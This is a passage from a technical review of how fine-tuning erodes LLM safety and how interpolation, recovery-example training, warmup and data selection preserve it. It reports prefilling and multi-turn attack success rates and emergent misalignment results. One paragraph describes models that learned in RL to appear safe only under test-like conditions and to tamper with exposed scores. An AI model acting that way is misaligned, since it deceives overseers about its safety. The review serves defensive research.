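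Fine-tuning made every model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones often brought attack success back close to its original level, while task performance held steady or improved. Safety and task skill changed smoothly as the mixing weight $\lambda$ varied. Mixing also recovered much of Llama-3-8B's lost ability to follow detailed instructions. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, helped only slightly.

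Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by task performance on validation data, not by safety. Their comparison methods were weak because they did not include a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint, and early stopping might have achieved some of the same benefit. They fine-tuned only on harmless data and tested only direct harmful requests, so the results don't show whether mixing restores resistance to jailbreaks. All fine-tuning used LoRA, so their mixing amounted to reducing the adapter's strength.

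Mixing every layer in the same proportion may be unnecessary. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that merges only the layers where fine-tuning has damaged safety, and it reports a better balance of safety and skill than rival defences on four language models. The method needs a separate model trained on safety data to merge with, but a developer can reuse it for several tasks.

The best proportion varies between models. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) used interpolation to recover general ability after extra safety training. For each model, the researchers chose the largest proportion of the safety-trained model, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the original model's. That proportion was 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

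### Diluting emergent misalignment

The closest study of mixing and emergent misalignment is *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* by Zhou and Rodolà (2026). They took LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, and mixed each with a harmless adapter of the same size. They measured how often the mixed model gave bad answers in the trained domain and how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions.

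The table, from one of their comparisons, shows each behaviour's rate as a percentage of its rate in the undiluted model.

| Share of the misaligned adapter | Qwen, general questions | Qwen, trained domain | Llama, general questions | Llama, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 85% | 63% | 82% |
| 80% | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| 75% | 36% | 57% | 25% | 53% |
| 70% | 34% | 50% | 16% | 46% |
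| 60% | 5% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

With half of the adapter removed, both behaviours had almost disappeared. The decline was gradual but far from proportional. Removing a quarter of the adapter removed about two thirds or more of the broad misalignment, and the steepest fall came well before the halfway point. By contrast, random weight changes at the edge of the safety basin made refusals fail in almost a single step.

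Broad misalignment faded faster than the trained behaviour in most conditions. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of four adapters and seven proportions, and it was never significantly reversed. Two other harmless adapters gave the same pattern on Llama, and so did scaling down the misaligned adapter alone, which is the same as interpolating with the starting model. One exception was an adapter trained for information retrieval, which removed both behaviours at a share of only 10% when mixed in at its natural size.

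Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60% of the numbers in an adapter's weight change, the trained behaviour retained roughly 20 to 30% of its strength and the broad behaviour never more than about 10%. The single-tendency model from the discussion of early stopping is a simpler explanation. With the same invented numbers, scaling the adapter to 70% lowers the general tendency from 5 to 3.5. This reduces harmful answers only from nearly 100% to 95% in the trained domain, but from 50% to 5% on general questions. If this is right, broad misalignment appears later in training and disappears sooner when the adapter is scaled down because it requires a stronger general tendency than misalignment in the trained domain.

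An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* is consistent with this. As the researchers added more of a pattern linked to misalignment to a model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with nearly all answers still coherent. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. At low doses, the pattern was present, but an ordinary test would detect almost no change.

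Interpolating between a fine-tuned model and its starting model can produce a model that looks safer than it is. Zhou and Rodolà warn that a developer who tests only general questions may find no misalignment even though the model still gives bad medical advice. Broad misalignment may also survive in a weaker form. Soligo and colleagues found hidden misalignment by scaling up the weight changes from fine-tuning, and interpolation scales these changes down, so it may hide misalignment that a suggestive prompt or further training could bring back.

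Averaging separate runs is unlikely to help if all of them learned the broad solution. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed the medical and financial adapters in equal parts, the merged adapter kept 95% of the two originals' average broad misalignment on Qwen and 92% on Llama. The adapters were trained on different domains, but both had learned the same general harm. Averaging late checkpoints from a single misaligned run should have the same weakness.

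Merging may also fail to reproduce good generalization. Zhou and Rodolà studied models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In 23.7% of cases, a model trained on two such tasks together extracted a secret word that the other model was concealing. Neither single-task model exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. On Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two single-task changes captured only 37% of the squared size of the joint model's change, and no weighted sum of the two could produce the rest. If safety training generalizes further because a model learns from several kinds of example together, merging separately trained models may not be a substitute.

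All of these dilution experiments used LoRA. Full fine-tuning also changes parts of the network that the adapters do not change, and it is unknown whether broad misalignment would still fade first.

### Choosing the mixing proportion

Interpolation takes little compute because every candidate model comes from one training run. It is useful when fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened a model's refusals. If the data are harmful, interpolation leaves some of the harmful behaviour the model learned, so the developer should fix the data first.

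1. Before mixing, set a minimum for task skill and a limit on how much worse than its control the model may be, as when choosing a checkpoint. Keep one set of test questions aside for the final check.
2. Build mixed models with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measure their loss on held-out task examples. If the loss rises above the straight line between the two ends, there is a barrier, and it is better to choose an earlier checkpoint or retrain at a lower learning rate.
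3. Find the smallest $\lambda$ that reaches the minimum skill. Then try values 0.02 to 0.05 apart just below it, because behaviour can change quickly over a short range.
4. Test that model on harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. *SLIM* (2026), a method for merging several models, provides a useful score, $S = (R_h + 100 - R_b)/2$, where $R_h$ and $R_b$ are the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones scores 80. One that refuses 80% and 5% scores 87.5, so the developer should also set a separate minimum for $R_h$.
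5. Test for misalignment on general questions, in the trained domain, and with prompts that resemble the training data. Mix the control with the starting model at the same $\lambda$ and give it the same prompts.
6. Compare the mixed model with an earlier checkpoint of equal skill, and keep whichever is safer.
7. Confirm the choice with the unused questions, and test again after any further fine-tuning.

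## Whether optimization choices can make safety training less shallow

Mixing weights can repair some of the damage from later fine-tuning, but the original safety training may also be too shallow. If it changes only the first few words of a model's replies, a small later change can undo it. Developers have tried to make safety training less shallow by changing its data, objective or settings, and the evidence is strongest for better data. Settings can still matter a great deal for preserving safety during later fine-tuning. In one experiment, ten steps of warmup prevented most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data.

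### Why a refusal can be only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the depth of safety training by comparing chat models with the base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken model. At each position $k$ in the answer they calculated

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

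where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

The opening words alone could make a base model look safe. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin with such an apology rarely go on to give what was asked for, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely, without changing the rest of its behaviour.

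Suppose a chat model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001, but completes it 90% of the time once it has begun. It complies with 0.09% of harmful requests, so it passes any ordinary test. But in a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the reply and succeeds 90% of the time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, such attacks worked 42.1% of the time with five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% with 40.

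Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards on its own replies, and if it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings to practice recovering from.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Under the paper's assumptions, the first update barely changes late tokens because the base model already continues a given opening consistently, and an induction argument extends this to later steps. If that is right, training for longer on the same examples will mostly keep changing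 the early tokens. To change the later ones, a developer has to use examples in which continuing consistently is wrong.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues built such examples by cutting off a harmful answer partway through and following it with a refusal. The text reads oddly, since it switches from instructions to "I cannot fulfill your request" without a transition. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

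$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ is the refusal. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the model's original answers $y'$ to keep the model useful. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training used 256 harmful requests, $\alpha = 0.2$ and 10 epochs.

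| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many samples at different settings | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The difference from the base model now extended much further into harmful answers. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also stayed safer after further fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries, complying with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model after the same training. It was still vulnerable to deliberate attack. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 55.2% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the original.

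The table compares a model that had extra safety training with one that had none, so some of the gain might come from the extra training alone. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) partly control for this in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They trained models using DPO with and without harmful openings in the data, and found that the openings made a large difference to the success of prefilling attacks.

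Zhao and colleagues also found that recovery examples can make safety training deeper within a reply without making it hold up over several turns of conversation. On Llama-3-8B, supervised training with these examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 7.1%. Multi-turn attacks, which lead the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, still worked 51.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% before. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data contained no long conversations. A model trained by another method, which alters its internal representations of harmful content, was more vulnerable to prefilling attacks (33.8%) than to multi-turn attacks (21.3%).

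The training objective mattered too. With DPO, prefilling attacks still succeeded 21.0% of the time, and the model's probabilities changed mostly in the first few tokens. Zhao and colleagues explain that DPO's gradient shrinks once the model clearly prefers the refusal to the harmful answer, even if it would not yet refuse reliably. They combined recovery examples with a term that makes harmful answers less likely, and gave more weight to the tokens that turn a reply towards refusal. This reduced the success rate to 3.4% for prefilling attacks and 44.7% for multi-turn attacks.

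### What later work has changed in the picture

A model can recognize harm deep in a reply even when it goes on writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless replies using the model's internal activity at those tokens, while the surrounding tokens carried much less of this signal. Safety training may therefore have a shallow effect on the model's behaviour but a deeper one on its ability to detect harm. If so, some of the problem could be fixed when the model is used, without further training.

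*ShallowDefend* moves the point at which the model decides by training it to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so much of the safety still depends on a few tokens, though no longer the first ones. Training also made the reply itself somewhat harder to corrupt.

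*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also does not assume that the important tokens come first. It finds them by comparing the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model assign to each token of a safe reply, then constrains those tokens during later fine-tuning. This approach better suits models whose refusals vary in wording or come after some reasoning.

### Varying the settings of safety training

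Most of the evidence on learning rates, schedules and stopping points concerns fine-tuning that happens after safety training. A few studies vary the safety training itself and then test the model against attacks or on new kinds of request. They cover the learning rate, number of epochs and order of the data, but none compares learning rate schedules or averages weights.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing how the stopping point matters. They tested Gemma-2-2B against prefilling attacks throughout 10 epochs of safety training. Most of the improvement came in the first epoch, and most methods reached their best balance of safety and general ability within three. Later epochs added little resistance, though they often made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer who stopped after one epoch would therefore get most of the gain in depth, but the model might refuse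 more harmless requests.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate when teaching a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse. A rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best for all three datasets tried. At $1\times10^{-6}$ the model stayed much more vulnerable to attack, presumably because it had learned too little. Higher rates made it less safe and worse at reasoning. The advice to use a low rate when fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't carry over to safety training, where a rate can easily be too low.

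Within a sensible range, the settings may matter less. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports results for 60 combinations of settings for safety fine-tuning, with learning rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ and one to three epochs. The model did consistently well across them. The best combination used the lowest rate, two epochs and a batch size of 1, which means many steps.

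The largest gains from changing how training proceeds, with the examples held fixed, come from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safeguards others had removed, and retrained them with DPO. For each request, they measured whether the model's own answer was closer to the safe example or the unsafe one, and ranked the requests from easy to hard. Their method splits the ranked data into three stages. Within each stage, the share of examples available at step $t$ of $T$ grows as

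$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ is the initial share. With $c_0 = 0.1$, for example, about half of the stage's examples would be available a quarter of the way through. After each stage, the current model replaces the reference model that DPO uses for comparison.

The table gives averages over the three models. The harmful requests come from three benchmarks that differ from the training data.

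| Training method | Harmful answers | Prefilling success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% | 40.8% |
| Growing pool of examples | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Three stages, new reference each time | 19.1% | 34.9% |
| Growing pool and three stages | 9.9% | 22.6% |

All the methods used the same number of steps, except that the full method used fewer on one model. The gains came with near-zero refusal of harmless requests and held across three seeds.

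It is less clear that the full method made safety *deeper*. It suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO over a whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. Since these ratios are similar, the method seems to have strengthened safety by about the same factor everywhere instead of shifting it towards later tokens. Similarly, harmful answers fell by 75% in categories that were rare in training and 73% in common ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav emphasize that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories, but those started with a higher rate of harmful answers.

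Replacing the reference model might explain part of this. DPO scales the gradient on each example by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $m$ measures how much more strongly the model prefers the safe answer than the reference does. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in this experiment, the factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once $m$ reaches 30. A new reference resets $m$ to zero, which returns the factor to 0.5 and lets the model move further from where it began. Ordinary DPO with a lower $\beta$ would also allow more movement, so it would be a useful control. The staged runs also had learning rate restarts if each stage began a new schedule.

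### Ten steps of warmup

Developers can also try to protect shallow safety training during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues did this by limiting how far the first few tokens could change. For each token $y_t$ of a training answer, their loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\rho_t\right), \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

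where $\rho_t$ is how many times more probable the token has become since fine-tuning began. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $2/(1+\rho_t^{\beta_t})$. When a token has become three times as probable, this factor is 0.2 if $\beta_t = 2$ but 0.94 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the early tokens soon stopped changing while the later ones learned almost normally.

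Because $\rho_t$ starts at 1, the constraint has no effect on the first step. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, and separately tested how much this warmup contributed. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests after each kind of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rate was at most 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warmup | Constrained | Constrained, warmup |
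|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |

When the fine-tuning data was harmless, warmup alone gave nearly all the protection, and task performance stayed the same. Adding the constraint gave little further protection and lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.6% to 37.4%. The paper's main results compare training that used both the constraint and warmup with ordinary training that used neither, which makes the constraint look more useful on harmless data than it was. When the fine-tuning data was harmful, warmup alone gave no protection and the constraint was essential.

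Warmup changed the start of the run. Its benefit did not come from shortening the total distance the weights could move, because ten steps of linear warmup remove the equivalent of only 4.5 full steps, under 1% of a run of more than 600 steps at a constant rate. Without warmup, the model trained on summaries already complied with 22.1% of harmful requests after 10 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat models assign high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the new data lack. Correcting this mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, which refusals depend on.

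This is the clearest case so far of a schedule changing what survives fine-tuning. The runs with the 29 schedules discussed earlier could not have shown this effect, because they all used harmful data. The drop on dialogue summaries, from about 77 compliant answers out of 330 to about 13, is far too large to be sampling noise in the test. But the ablation covers one older chat model at one learning rate and includes no measure of variation between seeds. Gemma, fine-tuned on the same summaries at a quarter of the learning rate and without warmup, complied with only 2.0% of requests. A low peak rate might therefore make warmup unnecessary, but warmup requires no extra compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

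### Defences against emergent misalignment

Protecting refusals does not necessarily stop narrow harmful training from causing broad misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They wanted each defence to prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow behaviour and ordinary tasks, since a defence that blocks all learning is useless to customers.

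| Defence | Broad misalignment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Prevented | Blocks the narrow behaviour and can slow harmless learning |
| Adding an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training | Prevented in supervised training | Can stop reinforcement learning from working |
| System prompt calling the assistant evil during training | Prevented at 32 billion parameters, less well at 7 billion | Weakens the narrow behaviour |
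| Mixing in random harmless chat | Partly prevented | Less coherent answers |
| Mixing in selected harmless chat | Prevented | Extra models needed to select the data |

Adding an evil direction or prompt during training is meant to keep the model from learning the bad trait. If the addition already produces the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it, and the trait should disappear when the developer removes the addition.

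Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty blocked the narrow behaviour because they applied it to the fine-tuning data itself, where it directly opposes what the model is being trained to do. Soligo and colleagues applied their penalty only to text on other subjects, and their model's behaviour stayed narrow.

The method that did best overall selects harmless examples that a misaligned model finds surprising. For each example $d$, it calculates

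$$s_d=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An example with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5. Becoming generally harmful would raise the loss on the highest-scoring examples, so mixing them in makes the broad solution a worse fit. Many of the top examples were refusals, which led to incoherent answers, so the researchers removed them.

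A company that relies on selected data should still test its model on prompts that resemble the harmful data, as with the repairs that Dubiński and colleagues tried.

### Whether reinforcement learning does better

Some researchers expect reinforcement learning (RL) to preserve safety better than supervised fine-tuning. In RL the model learns from its own answers, which it already finds likely, so each update should change it less than training on someone else's text would. Joshi and colleagues' results fit this, since a model trained on its own answers learned more of the bar exam for the same amount of forgetting. But that experiment did not use RL, and learning from its own answers also keeps a model from practising recovery after a harmful start.

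The strongest evidence that RL can spread good behaviour widely comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one given the same amount of ordinary RL, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

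In another version, the new conversations were only about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on the questions used to detect emergent misalignment rose by 3.7 points, which could have been chance. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, since good training in one narrow area improved behaviour in many others.

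The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the 10 evaluations improved significantly, while rewarding the traits improved seven. Part of the gain came with more caution, as the model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

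Its good behaviour was also harder to remove. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its scores fell by an average of 0.26 on two health tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.10 on three broader alignment tests. For a model without the RL stage, the falls were 0.33 on the health tests and 0.36 on the alignment tests. The RL-trained model learned most of the bad medical behaviour but generalized it much less, which is close to a narrow solution without any penalty during fine-tuning. But the comparison model had no RL at all, so any long period of RL might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

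None of this compares RL with supervised training on the same behaviour. To test this, researchers could have the RL-trained model answer the training prompts, fine-tune a copy of the original model on the best of those answers, and compare the two models when they perform equally well on the trained traits. The comparison should include prefilling attacks, since broad improvement across tests doesn't guarantee that a model can recover when its response begins with harmful text.

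RL can entrench bad behaviour as well as good. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with small loopholes in the reward. Models trained in them learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence and to tamper with an exposed score. Their ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved as they learned these shortcuts, some of which spread through later training or became harder to remove.

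Which traits RL strengthens may depend heavily on the model it starts from. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, by researchers at Geodesic, describes this as the rich getting richer. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability $p$, and showing it earns an extra reward $d$. In the simplest form of RL, the trait's logit $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=d\,p(1-p)$$

because the model can be rewarded only for what it actually does. Starting from $p = 0.1$, the trait takes $13.3/d$ units of time to reach 50%. Starting from 0.01, it takes $108.2/d$, about eight times as long. Recovery after a harmful opening is a trait of this kind if the model almost never writes such an opening. A developer could supply the openings during RL, much as the recovery examples do in supervised training.

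*Physics of RL* uses a similar toy model to study how reward-seeking might emerge. A commenter on it notes that RL across varied tasks might favour motives that are useful in all of them, if what the model learns in one task carries over to the others. RL might also favour a motive that helps the model improve faster, even if it brings little reward at first. These are models of what could happen, and it is much harder to measure which pressures make a trait more common in a real training run.

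### Data, objective or settings

The fairest comparisons come from studies that vary more than one of these on the same model. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safe answers to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless examples. When the safe answers were copied directly from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, attacks on the trained model succeeded 38.0% of the time. With the same amount of data and the same training settings, the rate was 6.7% when the answers came from DeepSeek-R1 prompted to reason about the risks and refuse without hesitating.

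Much of the difference came from a subtle flaw in the data. Many of the original answers refused the harmful request but wavered about details such as whether to play the character a jailbreak prompt asked for. Removing other risky patterns from the data did not help, but removing this wavering as well cut attack success from 45.0% to 21.0%. Changing the learning rate could not have revealed this flaw. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* likewise reports that including more types of jailbreak in the training data improved resistance to types the model had not seen.

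The learning rate still mattered for all three datasets on which Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied it. A bad enough learning rate can cancel the benefit of good data, so the size of each effect depends on which learning rates and datasets the researchers compared. A low attack success rate can also come from excessive caution. When the researchers left out the 100 harmless examples, attack success fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but the model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests.

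In experiments by Qi and colleagues, warmup was nearly as effective as a new objective at preserving safety during later fine-tuning on harmless data, but the objective helped far more when the data were harmful. Both results come from one model, and the researchers had carefully chosen the new objective's settings, while ordinary training used a single learning rate.

A fairer experiment would give each approach the same number of trial runs. Researchers could start from one base model and train it with and without recovery examples, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO, at several learning rates and with two or three schedules. They would use one set of attacks to choose the best settings for each combination of data and objective, then test the resulting models on a separate set covering prefilling, long conversations and later fine-tuning. If tuning the settings closed most of the gap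 between models trained with and without recovery examples, optimization choices would matter more than the current evidence suggests.
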